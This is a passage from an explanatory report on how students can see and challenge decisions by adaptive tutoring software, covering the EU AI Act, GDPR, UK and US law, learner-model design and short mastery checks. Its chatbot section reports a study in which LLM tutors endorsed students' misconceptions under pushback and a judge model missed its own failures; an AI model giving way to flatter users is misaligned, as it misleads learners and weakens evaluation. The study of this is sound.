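The Commission can add uses to the list after weighing the criteria in Article 7, several of which fit schools rather well: whether a human can override the system, whether people can realistically opt out, whether they are in a weak position because of age or authority, and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. However, the Commission reviewed the list in May 2026 and concluded that it needed no immediate changes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

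### When the high-risk rules start

The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and late preparations by national governments.

Many systems will have longer than that to comply. Under the amended Article 111, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. This deadline will normally apply to public schools, though national law affects whether a school counts as a public authority. A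 private school that buys a placement tool in 2026 and never gets a redesigned version could in theory keep using it outside the rules indefinitely. Tutoring software changes all the time, so disputes will probably be about whether a given update was "significant".

A child who started secondary school at eleven in September 2026 will be nearly fifteen by August 2030.

### Explanations and complaints under the AI Act

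Article 86 gives an affected person the right to an explanation when a deployer, here the school, bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The school then has to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

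If a placement tool recommended the lower maths group and the school followed it, Rosa's parents could use Article 86 to ask what the tool recommended and how much weight the head of department gave it, but not to make anyone reconsider the decision. Article 86 also gives them no right to an explanation of the three weeks of fractions, unless a court prefers the wide reading of "steer".

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date given in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III and Article 86 is outside them. But Article 86 is about high-risk systems, and the article that makes a system high-risk is in the postponed part, so it is safest to assume that families can't make much use of the right before December 2027. Article 111 may delay it further for older systems, since it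 postpones the whole Act for the people who operate them.

Article 85 is broader and lets anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to the national market surveillance authority, which polices AI products. A teacher or a parents' association could complain, as well as the student. The authority enforces the Act but won't change a grade or a placement. The Future of Privacy Forum reported in summer 2026 that several member states had yet to appoint an authority, so some families may have no national authority to complain to. If the same company built a chatbot tutor and its underlying model, complaints about the tutor will generally end up with the Commission's AI Office, which the Omnibus put in charge of such systems.

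Two other duties will matter more in practice for public schools. From December 2027, deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system, and the assessment must cover their arrangements for complaints. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring schools to plan how people can challenge decisions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

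### When a decision is "solely automated"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018 and doesn't depend on the AI Act's categories. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

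Two conditions exclude most tutoring decisions from these rights. The first is that the decision must have a large enough effect. Joint guidelines on automated decisions from European data protection authorities give university admission as an example. The effect of a hint is clearly too small. A year without algebra might qualify, but the family would have to identify a decision among 10,800.

The second condition is that the decision must be based solely on automated processing. Under the authorities' guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant data. A teacher who clicks "accept" on thirty placements in two minutes doesn't meet that standard.

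The EU Court went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in her legal protection, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the bank would be unable to.

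Schools have the same gap. The head of department sees an estimate of 0.41 and a suggested group, but can't explain how the program produced them. The provider can explain them, but it didn't place the student. By analogy with SCHUFA, if the school nearly always follows the suggestion, the suggestion counts as the decision and Article 22 applies. The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA sold its scores to many banks and was responsible for them in its own right, whereas a tutoring provider usually processes data on the school's instructions, so the school is probably the one that has to answer.

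Oddly, if a teacher really looks at Rosa's work, the decision falls outside Article 22 and Rosa loses her right under that article to contest it. That's fair if the teacher gets it right, but if not, Rosa needs a way to contest the decision that doesn't depend on the software having acted alone.

The preamble to the GDPR recommends against making decisions about children that are solely automated and have significant effects. The authorities read this as a strong warning, not an absolute ban.

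### What a school has to explain

Article 15 of the GDPR gives everyone a right to a copy of their personal data, normally free and within a month. This right doesn't depend on how serious a decision is. Rosa's parents can ask for every answer she typed, how the program marked it, the dates and times, and the current estimate for each skill. That would be enough to show that her brother had used her account, or that answers of 0.5 had repeatedly been marked wrong. If her school doesn't hold the data, it has to get them from the provider, which is worth settling in the contract. With a chatbot tutor, her parents may get only transcripts, because the system may not store skill estimates.

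For automated decisions under Article 22, Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained what that means in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the credit-scoring company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a concise and understandable form. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it could help to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims trade secrecy, it has to give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

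A provider that sent Rosa's parents the four Bayesian numbers and the update rule would therefore fail the test. A good answer might be that the program put her below the cut-off for the upper group because it marked eleven of her last thirty fraction answers wrong, and that it would have put her above the cut-off if it had accepted decimals. A school could write that from the log. The school is legally required to give this explanation only for the placement, and only if the placement was automated, but the same kind of explanation also works for a topic she can't get past.

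### Why a wrong answer stays wrong

Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed. The Court limited this right for tests in a 2017 ruling, although it seems an obvious way to challenge a bad learner model.

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an open-book exam and wanted to see his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, so he could have access to them. But it added that the right to correction doesn't allow a candidate to change wrong answers. Whether data are accurate depends on their purpose, and an exam script is meant to record what the candidate knew on the day, which a wrong answer does accurately. The Court said a candidate could ask for a correction if, for example, the examiners had mixed up scripts and recorded someone else's answers as his,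 or had lost some of his pages.

For the five errors from the previous section and a simple typing slip, the ruling is fairly clear at the ends of the list and unclear in the middle.

| What is wrong with Rosa's record | Can she have it corrected under Article 16? |
|---|---|
| Her brother's answers on her account | Yes; this is the mixed-up script |
| She slipped and typed 7 for 1 | No; she did type 7 |
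| The program marked 0.5 wrong for 1/2 | Arguable; what she typed is accurate, but "incorrect" misleads about whether she can add fractions |
| A reading problem counted as "adding fractions" | Arguable, for the same reason |
| The estimate is too low because the slip rate doesn't suit her | Probably not as a correction, but she can ask to add evidence |
| The threshold is too high | No; it isn't data about her |

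For the rows marked "arguable", a school could reply that the program recorded its own evaluation accurately. But the record is meant to estimate her skill in fractions, and for that purpose a right answer marked wrong is false. The parents seem to have the better argument, though the Court hasn't ruled on a learner model. In the meantime, the right to complete the data is underrated. If she did five sums on paper in front of her teacher, the school would find it hard to refuse to add them to the record with a note.

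Regulators may go further than Nowak suggests. In 2020, when the pandemic cancelled exams, the International Baccalaureate awarded grades by a formula that included schools' past results. The Norwegian data protection authority notified the organisation that it intended to order it to correct the grades, because they reflected how other students had done and so were neither fair nor accurate for the students who received them. A notice of intent is weaker than a court ruling, but the same reasoning fits the slow learners and careful hint-users of the previous section, whose estimates partly reflect what the model assumes about everyone else.

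### The United Kingdom since 2025

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Article 22 banned significant decisions made solely by automated means, with some exceptions. The new articles allow these decisions, but tighter conditions remain for those that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

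In return, the organisation has to tell the person about every such decision, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. The new text defines "solely automated" as having no meaningful human involvement, and whoever applies the test has to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. That helps a student whose placement came mostly from a learner model. UK courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but needn't follow it.

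This makes little practical difference for a British school, because the test of how large a decision's effect must be hasn't changed, and the hint, the pace and the three weeks on fractions still fall below it. The rights to see and correct data remain. Parents of children at maintained schools in England also have a separate right to see the educational record within 15 school days. Since June 2026, organisations have had to provide a way to complain to them about their use of personal data and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. Any family can use this process, however small the decision.

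### The United States

No federal law in the United States gives students a general right to an explanation of an automated decision. The closest is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, which covers schools and universities that receive money from the Department of Education. A school must let parents inspect their child's education records within 45 days of a request, and parents can ask it to amend anything inaccurate or misleading. If the school refuses, they can have a hearing before someone with no direct interest in the outcome. If they lose, they can add a statement to the record, which the school must include whenever it shares the disputed part. These rights pass to the student at 18 or on starting university.

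FERPA covers education records, so the first question is whether a learner model is one. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that papers which classmates mark for each other aren't education records at that stage, and suggested that the term covers things like files in a records room or a permanent secure database. A company keeps the learner model in such a database on the school's behalf, so there is a good case that it is a record. But the Department of Education doesn't let families use the amendment process to dispute a grade or other academic judgement, and courts also tend to defer to that judgement. Much as in Nowak, the brother's session can be removed, but an estimate that the school stands behind probably remains. The Supreme Court also decided in 2002 that families can't sue under FERPA, so they can only complain to the Department.

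Most private schools below university level take no money from the U.S. Department of Education, so FERPA doesn't apply to them. If that is true of Alpha's private campuses, families there have whatever rights their contract gives them.

California's rules on automated decisions, which its privacy agency finalised in 2025, are much closer to the European ones. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use the technology for significant decisions must give notice beforehand, explain on request how they used it in the person's case, and often let people opt out. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision.

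The rules apply only to for-profit businesses above a certain size, for example those with annual revenue of more than about $26 million, so they don't cover public schools, public universities or non-profit colleges. In education, a "significant decision" means admission to a programme, the award of a credential, or suspension and expulsion. Placement in an ordinary maths group isn't on that list, although a family might argue that a selective track is a programme. A company that infers students' abilities by observing them systematically may also have to carry out a risk assessment, but that doesn't entitle the student to request anything.

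Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about education enrolment or opportunity, and given people reasons for a bad outcome, a chance to correct the data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. Before it took effect, legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027. The new law keeps the basic sequence of notice, explanation, correction and human review after an adverse decision. It is aimed at those doing business in the state, so it is doubtful that it applies to public school districts. A Colorado school should check the current text before relying on it, since the legislature has changed the law every year since passing it.

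### Children's rights

International instruments on children's rights are more generous than any of these laws, and much harder to enforce.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form a view the right to express it in all matters affecting them, and to have adults give it due weight. The right applies however minor the matter, so it covers a decision to keep a child on fractions for three weeks. The UN committee that monitors the Convention said in its 2021 comment on the digital environment that states should not let automated systems limit children's opportunities or development, and that children should be able to see and correct their data and object to its use. Nearly every country has ratified the Convention, but the United States has not.

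UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* says people should be able to get the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to put their case to a named member of staff who can review and correct it. The Recommendation isn't binding, but a school could copy that sentence into its policy almost unchanged.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, and requires them to provide remedies and a way to complain when AI significantly affects human rights, so a significance threshold applies here too. The modernised version of the Council's older data protection convention provides that nobody should be subject to a significant, purely automated decision without having their views considered.

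### Whether a family may refuse the software

Parents who dislike an adaptive tutoring system often want their child to stop using it, but hardly any law gives them a straightforward right to insist on that.

Under the GDPR, a person's right to stop a school from using their data depends on the school's legal basis for using it. People can withdraw consent, but regulators doubt that pupils and parents can freely consent to something the school wants. In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined a school board 200,000 kronor for taking attendance by facial recognition, although the families had agreed to it. Schools therefore usually rely on their public task as the legal basis. Article 21 then lets a person object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the school has to stop using the data unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh the objection.

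An objection under Article 21 of the GDPR is unlikely to succeed if the only reason is that the child dislikes screens. A child whose motor disability leads the program to mark right answers wrong has a much better case, as does one who is ill with anxiety over the program's targets. The Council of Europe's 2020 guidelines on children's data in education recommend that schools offer a suitable alternative, at no disadvantage to the child, when a family objects. The UK has also kept Article 21.

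A complaint can lead to software being withdrawn for all pupils. In 2022, after a father complained, the Danish data protection authority banned the municipality of Helsingør from using Google's laptops and classroom software in its schools. It suspended the ban within two months while the municipality worked on the problems. The dispute was about where the data went, and nobody had to show that the software taught badly.

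In the United States, public schools choose their teaching materials, and parents generally can't withdraw their children from parts of the curriculum. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), when it sided with Maryland parents who wanted, on religious grounds, to withdraw their children from lessons with certain storybooks. A family with a religious objection to AI teaching might try to rely on that ruling. Other families depend on state law, district policy or the school's goodwill. California's opt-out doesn't bind public schools, and it covers the decision rather than the lessons.

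A right to refuse is also a blunt tool, because the child may lose useful practice along with the bad threshold.

### Decision by decision

In the table, "data rights" means the right to see stored data and have errors corrected. The EU column is based on the Commission's draft interpretation of the AI Act, which could change. The Article 86 rights listed there will have little effect before December 2027.

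| Decision | EU | UK | US, federal (FERPA) | California and Colorado, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next exercise or hint | Data rights only | Data rights only | Data rights, if the school keeps the record | None |
| Pace | Data rights; objection on personal grounds | Same as EU | Same as above | None |
| Permission to move on | Data rights; high-risk status arguable if a whole course depends on it | Data rights | Same as above | Probably none |
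| Alert to the teacher | Data rights; ban on emotion recognition | Data rights | Data rights, if the school keeps the alert | None |
| Report that feeds a grade | Explanation (AI Act, Article 86) if the effect is significant; human review if solely automated (GDPR, Article 22) | Human review if significant and solely automated | Correction of recording errors, but not of the grade | California: only if a credential depends on it, and only for-profit businesses. Colorado: possibly |
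| Course placement | Same as for the report, with a stronger claim to significance | Same as for the report, with a stronger claim to significance | Correction of the records behind it, but not of the placement | California: doubtful. Colorado: possibly, if the law covers the school |
| Admission | Explanation, and human review if solely automated | Human review if solely automated | None for applicants who never attend | California: notice, explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal in many cases, from for-profit businesses only. Colorado: explanation, correction and human review, if the law covers the school |

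## Showing students the system's reasons and letting them challenge them

For most decisions about what a student practises, the law at best lets a family see the data and correct errors in them. Whether Rosa can challenge her three weeks of fractions therefore depends on which features the provider built and the school turned on. She needs to see why the system is keeping her on fractions and have a way to respond that can change the decision.

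### What students can see

Open learner models usually show the student a bar for each skill, which fills up as she practises. Most are view-only. According to *Open Learner Models and Learning Analytics Dashboards* (2018), a review of the research, 39% of newly reported open learner models accepted input from the user.

A single bar for "fractions" shows Rosa that she is behind, which she already knows. A bar for each sub-skill would show her more but would be harder to read, a trade-off that Guerra-Hollstein, Barria-Pineda and colleagues (2017) raise in *Fine-Grained Open Learner Models*. To dispute the estimate, she would need to see which answers lowered it, and neither display lists them.

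The bars can still help students learn. Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven redesigned the bars in an equation tutor so that students had to judge their own skill, and the bars updated only after a delay. Among 62 seventh-graders, those who had the new bars did significantly better on the final test. The trial was small, but the idea is also useful for challenges. If the software asks Rosa how well she can add fractions before showing its own estimate, a large gap between her rating and the estimate is a sign that somebody should look into it.

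### Explanations mostly raise trust

Several experiments have tested what happens when a tutor explains its choices. Nearly all of them measured whether students trusted or accepted the choices more, which doesn't show whether students could tell when a choice was wrong.

In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) studied university students who were learning an algorithm from an interactive simulation. The software predicted whether each student would learn more or less from the session and gave hints to those it expected to learn less, such as to stop pressing Reset so often. Some students also had a button that explained why a hint had appeared. The analysis excluded 25 of the 72 participants because they never received a hint, leaving 17 students without the button and 30 with it. Of those 30, 24 used it.

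The 24 students who used the button trusted the hints more than the group without it, found them more helpful and were keener to have them again. They didn't learn significantly more, gaining 49% of the marks still available to them after the first test, against 45% for the other group. Despite their greater trust, they also didn't report a significantly better understanding of why the hints had appeared. The difference in trust may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers left out the six students who ignored the button but could not leave out similar students from the other group.

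Results were similar among school pupils. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert divided 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 into three groups on a Belgian maths site. One group saw a real explanation of each recommended exercise, which said that it matched the pupil's level and showed how many attempts other pupils had needed. Another saw an empty explanation, roughly "the algorithm calculated this", and the third saw none. The real explanations raised a combined trust score based on questions about qualities such as competence, honesty and transparency, but didn't significantly change pupils' answers to a direct question about trust. The empty explanation did no better than none, which is reassuring, though with about twelve pupils per group the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

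In a larger experiment on the same site, Ooge, Dereu and Verbert (2023, *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact*) gave some pupils a slider to raise or lower their own estimated level. They analysed data from 71 pupils, who each did six exercises. The slider alone made no significant difference to trust. When pupils also saw a chart of how the slider and their answers had changed their level, their trust was 0.78 points higher on a seven-point scale, and perceived transparency 1.04 points higher, than among pupils who had neither. Most of these pupils saw their level go up, so part of the effect may be that they were pleased with the result.

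The same tendency appears in students' behaviour. In *Investigation on Practical Effects of the Explanation* (2022), an experiment with 281 students at a Japanese high school, students clicked on more of the recommended exercises when the software explained its recommendations. That is good if the recommendations are good. None of these experiments tested whether explanations helped students catch a deliberately wrong estimate, so they can't show whether a student in Rosa's position would trust the software less, as she should.

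Many students also don't read explanations. Ooge, Vanneste and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents*, watched six adolescents use a chart that placed recommended exercises close to the pupil's level. All six found the chart unclear at first, and two skipped the text above it. One of them thought the dots, which stood for exercises, were other pupils, and so formed a sensible but wrong theory of how the software worked. Teachers got more out of the chart than pupils did. Two pupils said they would want an explanation only at certain moments, such as when they were making a lot of mistakes, and that seems the right time to offer one.

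If students have to ask for explanations, those who could use one may never open it. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) tailored the explanations to students who score low on conscientiousness and on enjoyment of hard thinking, and who generally don't ask for them. These students then used the explanations more, understood the hints better and learned more.

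### Why an explanation rarely settles a dispute

Suppose the software shows Rosa that two more right answers would have let her move on. She can learn from this counterfactual explanation how to satisfy the rule, but it doesn't help her show that the rule gave the wrong result in her case.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) turn this into a general argument in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They prove that, for three common kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals, a conflict between the explanation and a person's common sense doesn't show that the decision is wrong, even on the generous assumption that the person's common sense is correct. For example, if an explanation of a loan decision shows that the bank's model favours people who ask for bigger loans, the model is wrong about some cases similar to the applicant's, but its decision about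 that applicant may still be right. Almost every model is wrong somewhere, so the bank has no reason yet to change its decision.

They then ask what evidence ought to change the decision by the decision-maker's own standards, and find three sorts:

- **Wrong data.** The record contains something false, and the decision would be different without it. Rosa's brother using her account is the obvious case.
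- **Equally good models that disagree.** Developers make arbitrary choices when they build a model, and other choices would have given a model that is just as accurate overall but judges some people differently. If three in ten such models would have let a student move on, the chance that holding her back was wrong is at least about 30%.
- **New evidence.** The person brings something that the model never considered, and it outweighs what the model had.

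For a school, new evidence is the most useful of these, because a student can produce it by doing some fraction problems on the spot. Comparing models is the least useful, because the provider would have to build and run several. The guarantee also holds only if the data are right, since ten models that all count Rosa's 0.5 as a mistake will probably agree with each other.

Explanations still matter, as long as they show the data. If a screen lists Rosa's answers beside the expected ones, she can see the problem in seconds. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people test the model with corrected data, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* proposes something similar, with a limited number of tries. Rosa could ask what her estimate would be if the rejected decimals had been marked correct.

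The argument works best when both sides want the same thing, as when a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. This is only partly true in schools. A student and a teacher mostly both want the student to work on the right topic. But a student who is bored with fractions may say she knows them, and one whose practice score counts towards a grade has a reason to say so even if she doesn't. The evidence therefore has to be hard to fake.

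### Ways to answer back

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, say that people need more than an explanation to contest a decision. They also need a way to object and a process for reviewing the objection. The paper cites a survey of social media users in which many of the 230 who had appealed against a platform's decision struggled to do so. Some could find no instructions, and others never got a reply. Students would have much the same experience with a "report a problem" button that nobody monitors.

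Tutoring software can offer several routes, which differ mainly in what the student's word is worth.

| Route | What the student does | What the software or school does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | Leaves the exercise or topic | Serves something else and keeps the estimate as it was | The same obstacle returns later |
| "I know this" | Says so | Raises the estimate | Anyone can say so |
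| Test out | Takes a short test | Lets her move on if she passes | A marking fault will affect the test too |
| Report a marking error | Flags one answer | Sends it to the provider for review | The reply may come weeks later, or never |
| Ask for a person | Sends the teacher a message | The teacher looks at the work | It depends on the teacher's time |
| Negotiate the estimate | Gives her own estimate and her reasons | Shows its evidence, then looks for agreement or tests her | It takes longer and is harder to build |

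Negotiation is the oldest of these ideas in research on open learner models. In the mid-1990s, Susan Bull and Helen Pain built Mr Collins, a program for learners of Portuguese. For each grammar rule, it stored one figure for the program's confidence that the student knew the rule and another for the student's own confidence. A student who disagreed with the program's figure could ask for its evidence, accept it, suggest a compromise, or answer a question to prove their point. Vania Dimitrova's STyLE-OLM, from the early 2000s, went further by having the student and the program build a diagram together to discuss the student's understanding of technical terms. Either could question or challenge what the other had added.

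The lasting idea from Mr Collins is that the student could always change her own figure but had to persuade the program to change its figure. Students seem comfortable with this arrangement. In the slider paper, Ooge and colleagues cite a study by Mabbott and Bull in which learners were more comfortable suggesting changes to their learner model than having full control of it. Conati and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that students trusted a tutor more when they couldn't change its assessment of them.

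Recent designs for schools tend to let students steer the system instead, as with the slider on the Belgian site. The site used Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, which rise with each right answer and fall with each wrong one. A right answer to a typical exercise was worth about 48 points. A student rated 1,500 who pushed the slider all the way gained 150, about as much as three right answers. That much influence is fine for choosing tomorrow's practice, but too much for a rating that decides who moves on to the next topic.

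### How well students choose for themselves

The evidence on letting students control their own practice is mostly old and not encouraging. *Learner-Control Effects* (1996) pooled 24 studies of computer-based teaching and found a small negative effect on average. It also cited several earlier reviews which concluded that control works less well for younger and less able students. Education Week (2014) reported on a later meta-analysis by Karich, Burns and Maki, which covered 18 studies from 1996 to 2012, eight of them with school-age students. The average effect was 0.05 standard deviations, close to zero.

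In an earlier classroom study by Long and Aleven, students who could choose their own problems and saw no estimate of their skills picked ones they had already mastered 34% of the time. Some students admitted that they would keep choosing easy problems if the software let them.

The researchers then let pupils and the tutor share the choice of problems, in an experiment with 294 pupils at five middle schools. In the shared version, pupils picked the level, the tutor picked the problem, and skill bars showed which levels pupils had mastered. A tutorial, stars and messages encouraged them to work on the levels they hadn't. These pupils picked a level they had already mastered for only 1.4% of their problems. They also learned slightly more than pupils whose tutor made every choice (an effect of 0.30 standard deviations), though many had done so well on the first test that they had little left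 to learn. The advantage didn't carry over to the next part of the course, and pupils didn't enjoy the shared version significantly more.

Pupils still chose problems well after the researchers removed the stars and messages but left the bars showing the system's estimate. They had already mastered about 2% of the problems they chose. Showing students the estimate may therefore matter most, but their teachers were also in the room, sometimes telling them to move on to the new levels, and that probably helped.

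Disputing an estimate is easier for a student than planning her own practice, because she only has to notice that something looks wrong. Poor self-assessment still causes problems. Students who overrate themselves will lose a few minutes on failed challenges, but those who underrate themselves won't challenge at all. To help them, the software should offer a check without being asked, for instance after ten problems without mastery, the threshold Gong used to identify wheel-spinning.

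Students may also game the controls. Ooge and colleagues warn that a pupil could lower her level to get easier questions, or raise it to impress an inattentive teacher. The pupils in their study behaved reasonably and rarely raised their level after a bad set of exercises, but nothing was at stake for them.

### Three fresh questions

When a student says she already knows a topic, the software can ignore her claim, accept it, or test it with a few new questions. Rough arithmetic shows why the new questions are better.

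Suppose 100 students make this challenge and half of them are right. As in the earlier examples, a student who knows the skill slips on one question in ten, and one who doesn't know it guesses right on one in five. The check has three questions. A student who gets all three right moves on, and one who gets two right is given two more questions and has to get both right to move on.

| What happens to the challenge | Students who know the skill and move on (of 50) | Students who don't know it and move on (of 50) | Cost to each student |
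|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | More practice, perhaps for weeks |
| Automatic acceptance | 50 | 50 | None now; trouble later for those who were wrong |
| Short check | 46 | Fewer than 1 | Three to five questions |

The two extra questions are worth having. With three questions and no second chance, only 36 of the 50 students who know the skill would pass. The second chance raises that to 46, while a student who guesses every answer still passes about 1% of the time.

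This calculation makes the check look slightly more accurate than it is, because it assumes that a student either knows the skill or doesn't. A student who gets six in ten questions right would pass 37% of the time. That is tolerable for a practice topic, because a looser rule for moving on made little difference in the ALEKS experiment to what students remembered weeks later, but it would not be good enough for a course placement.

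Repeated attempts also weaken the check, because a guessing student would have an 11% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. The software should use new questions each time and refer the matter to a teacher after a second failure. A student who has failed twice and still insists has either badly misunderstood fractions or found a fault in the check, and either is worth five minutes of a teacher's time.

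### Rosa's notice, and what follows

Take the worse version of Rosa's case, in which the program rejects seven of her answers in ten. With the same four Bayesian numbers as before, and two wrong answers at the end of her last ten, the estimate is about 0.13. She should see something like this:

> **Adding fractions: more practice for now**
>
> 7 of your last 10 answers were marked wrong. The latest three were:
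>
> - 1/4 + 1/4: you typed 0.5, expected 1/2
> - 1/2 + 1/4: you typed 0.75, expected 3/4
> - 1/5 + 1/5: you typed 0.4, expected 2/5
>
> Does something look wrong? You can choose **My answers were right**, **I can already do this** or **Ask my teacher**.

Rosa will see the fault as soon as the answers are side by side, so the notice doesn't need to diagnose it. The notice leaves out the 13% estimate because it would discourage her and wouldn't be useful to her, but her teacher should see it, and so should Rosa if she asks. One pupil on the Belgian site wrote that a chart of one's level would be "pretty handy to see how bad you are at maths".

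Rosa chooses "My answers were right", and she has a point, since 0.5 equals 1/2. But re-marking all seven answers and letting her move on could be a mistake. She may have converted each fraction to a decimal on a calculator and added the decimals, which would give correct answers even if she still can't add fractions, and the log doesn't show whether she did this.

The check asks her to add 1/2 + 1/8, 2/3 + 1/6 and 3/10 + 1/5, with separate boxes for the top and bottom numbers of each answer. The second answer, 5/6, is awkward to write as a decimal because the digits never end. The boxes matter as much as the questions, because if the check used the same answer box and marking as the exercises, it would again reject seven in ten of her answers, and she would pass about 4% of the time.

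She gets all three right. If the software adds these answers to the old record, its estimate rises from 0.13 to 0.46, 0.82 and 0.96, which is just enough for her to move on. A careful designer might drop the allowance for learning during the check, since a test without feedback teaches very little. The estimate would then end at 0.93, and she would still be held back after a perfect check. It is better to set the disputed answers aside and start again from the initial 0.3. Three right answers then raise the estimate to 0.98, with or without that allowance.

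If an exercise involved more than one skill, the marking error may also have lowered the system's estimates of Rosa's ability in the others, so those need correcting too. The provider needs to know about the error, because other students will also type 0.5. Rosa's teacher should get a one-line note saying what happened, and Rosa should get a reply saying what changed, or that nothing did.

If she had got one question right out of three, she would stay on fractions, but she should not repeat the same exercises. After three weeks, a different explanation or a few minutes with the teacher makes more sense.

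### When the tutor is a chatbot

A chatbot tutor may have no estimate of a student's knowledge for her to dispute. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) notes that the evidence of what she knows is somewhere in the conversation. She can challenge a chatbot far more easily than a progress bar, but the chatbot may agree with her whether or not she is right.

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) measured how often this happens, using short dialogues built from 360 common misconceptions in six subjects, including maths and physics. A simulated student states the misconception and the tutor replies. The student then pushes back by claiming authority ("my notes say I'm right"), asking not to be told she is wrong, or using advanced jargon that doesn't fit the lesson. The tutors were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced.

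Across 4,529 replies, the tutors endorsed or blurred the mistake 14.1% of the time after the student pushed back. The two models had almost the same overall rate but different weak spots:

| Kind of pressure | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asking not to be corrected | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Using advanced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |

How confident the student sounded made little consistent difference.

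The 14.1% figure is less certain than it looks. Two language models judged each reply, and they agreed that the tutor had given way in only about 110 cases, or 2.4%. They disagreed on 530 others, which the researchers judged themselves, counting 520 as giving way. But when the researchers reread 98 replies that both models had passed, they found that the tutor had given way in 10. If that share held for all the passed replies, the true rate would be about 23%. A kind correction can be hard to tell from a polite surrender, so the rate depends a good deal on how strictly one defines giving way. GPT-5.2 as a judge also did not flag any of its own failures as a tutor, which is a good reason for a provider not to test its chatbot with the same model.

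The simulated student in these dialogues is always wrong, so a tutor that never changed its answer would get a perfect score but be useless to Rosa. When she says that her teacher accepts decimals, she is appealing to authority, just like the simulated student with the notes, and she may be telling the truth. Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that deferring to a teacher's conventions can be appropriate. A school that tests a chatbot needs dialogues in which the tutor is wrong as well as ones in which the student is.

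Persuasion is a poor way to settle what a student knows, however much testing is done. The chatbot can respond to a student's objection, explain her mistake and apologise for its own, but it shouldn't decide from the conversation that she has mastered the topic. That decision should come from the same kind of short check, with questions written in advance and a fixed answer key, so that the result doesn't depend on how well she pleads or argues.

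### Young children and disabled students

Children develop the ability to reason about how the past could have gone differently between the ages of five and twelve, according to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. A notice such as "if you had typed 1/2, you would have moved on" may therefore mean very little to a six-year-old. Younger children can still have a view about what they are doing now, and they could express it with "too easy" and "too hard" buttons that the software reads aloud. The full notice can go to a parent and the teacher, who can challenge the decision on the child's behalf.

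Exercises for young children often offer two pictures to choose from. A child who is guessing would pass a check made of such questions 22% of the time, compared with 1% for the questions assumed above, so having the child say the answer to an adult is a better check.

Text can be an obstacle for older students too. In the experiment by Conati and colleagues, university students who read English well found the hints less confusing when they had explanations, while weaker readers tended to find them more confusing. A school notice has to work for pupils with dyslexia and those still learning the language, so it should be short, use the pupil's own answers as examples, and come with audio. It also shouldn't use colour alone to convey information. Conati and colleagues excluded colour-blind people, so the generally good ratings for the explanation screens don't show whether the screens would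 work for that group.

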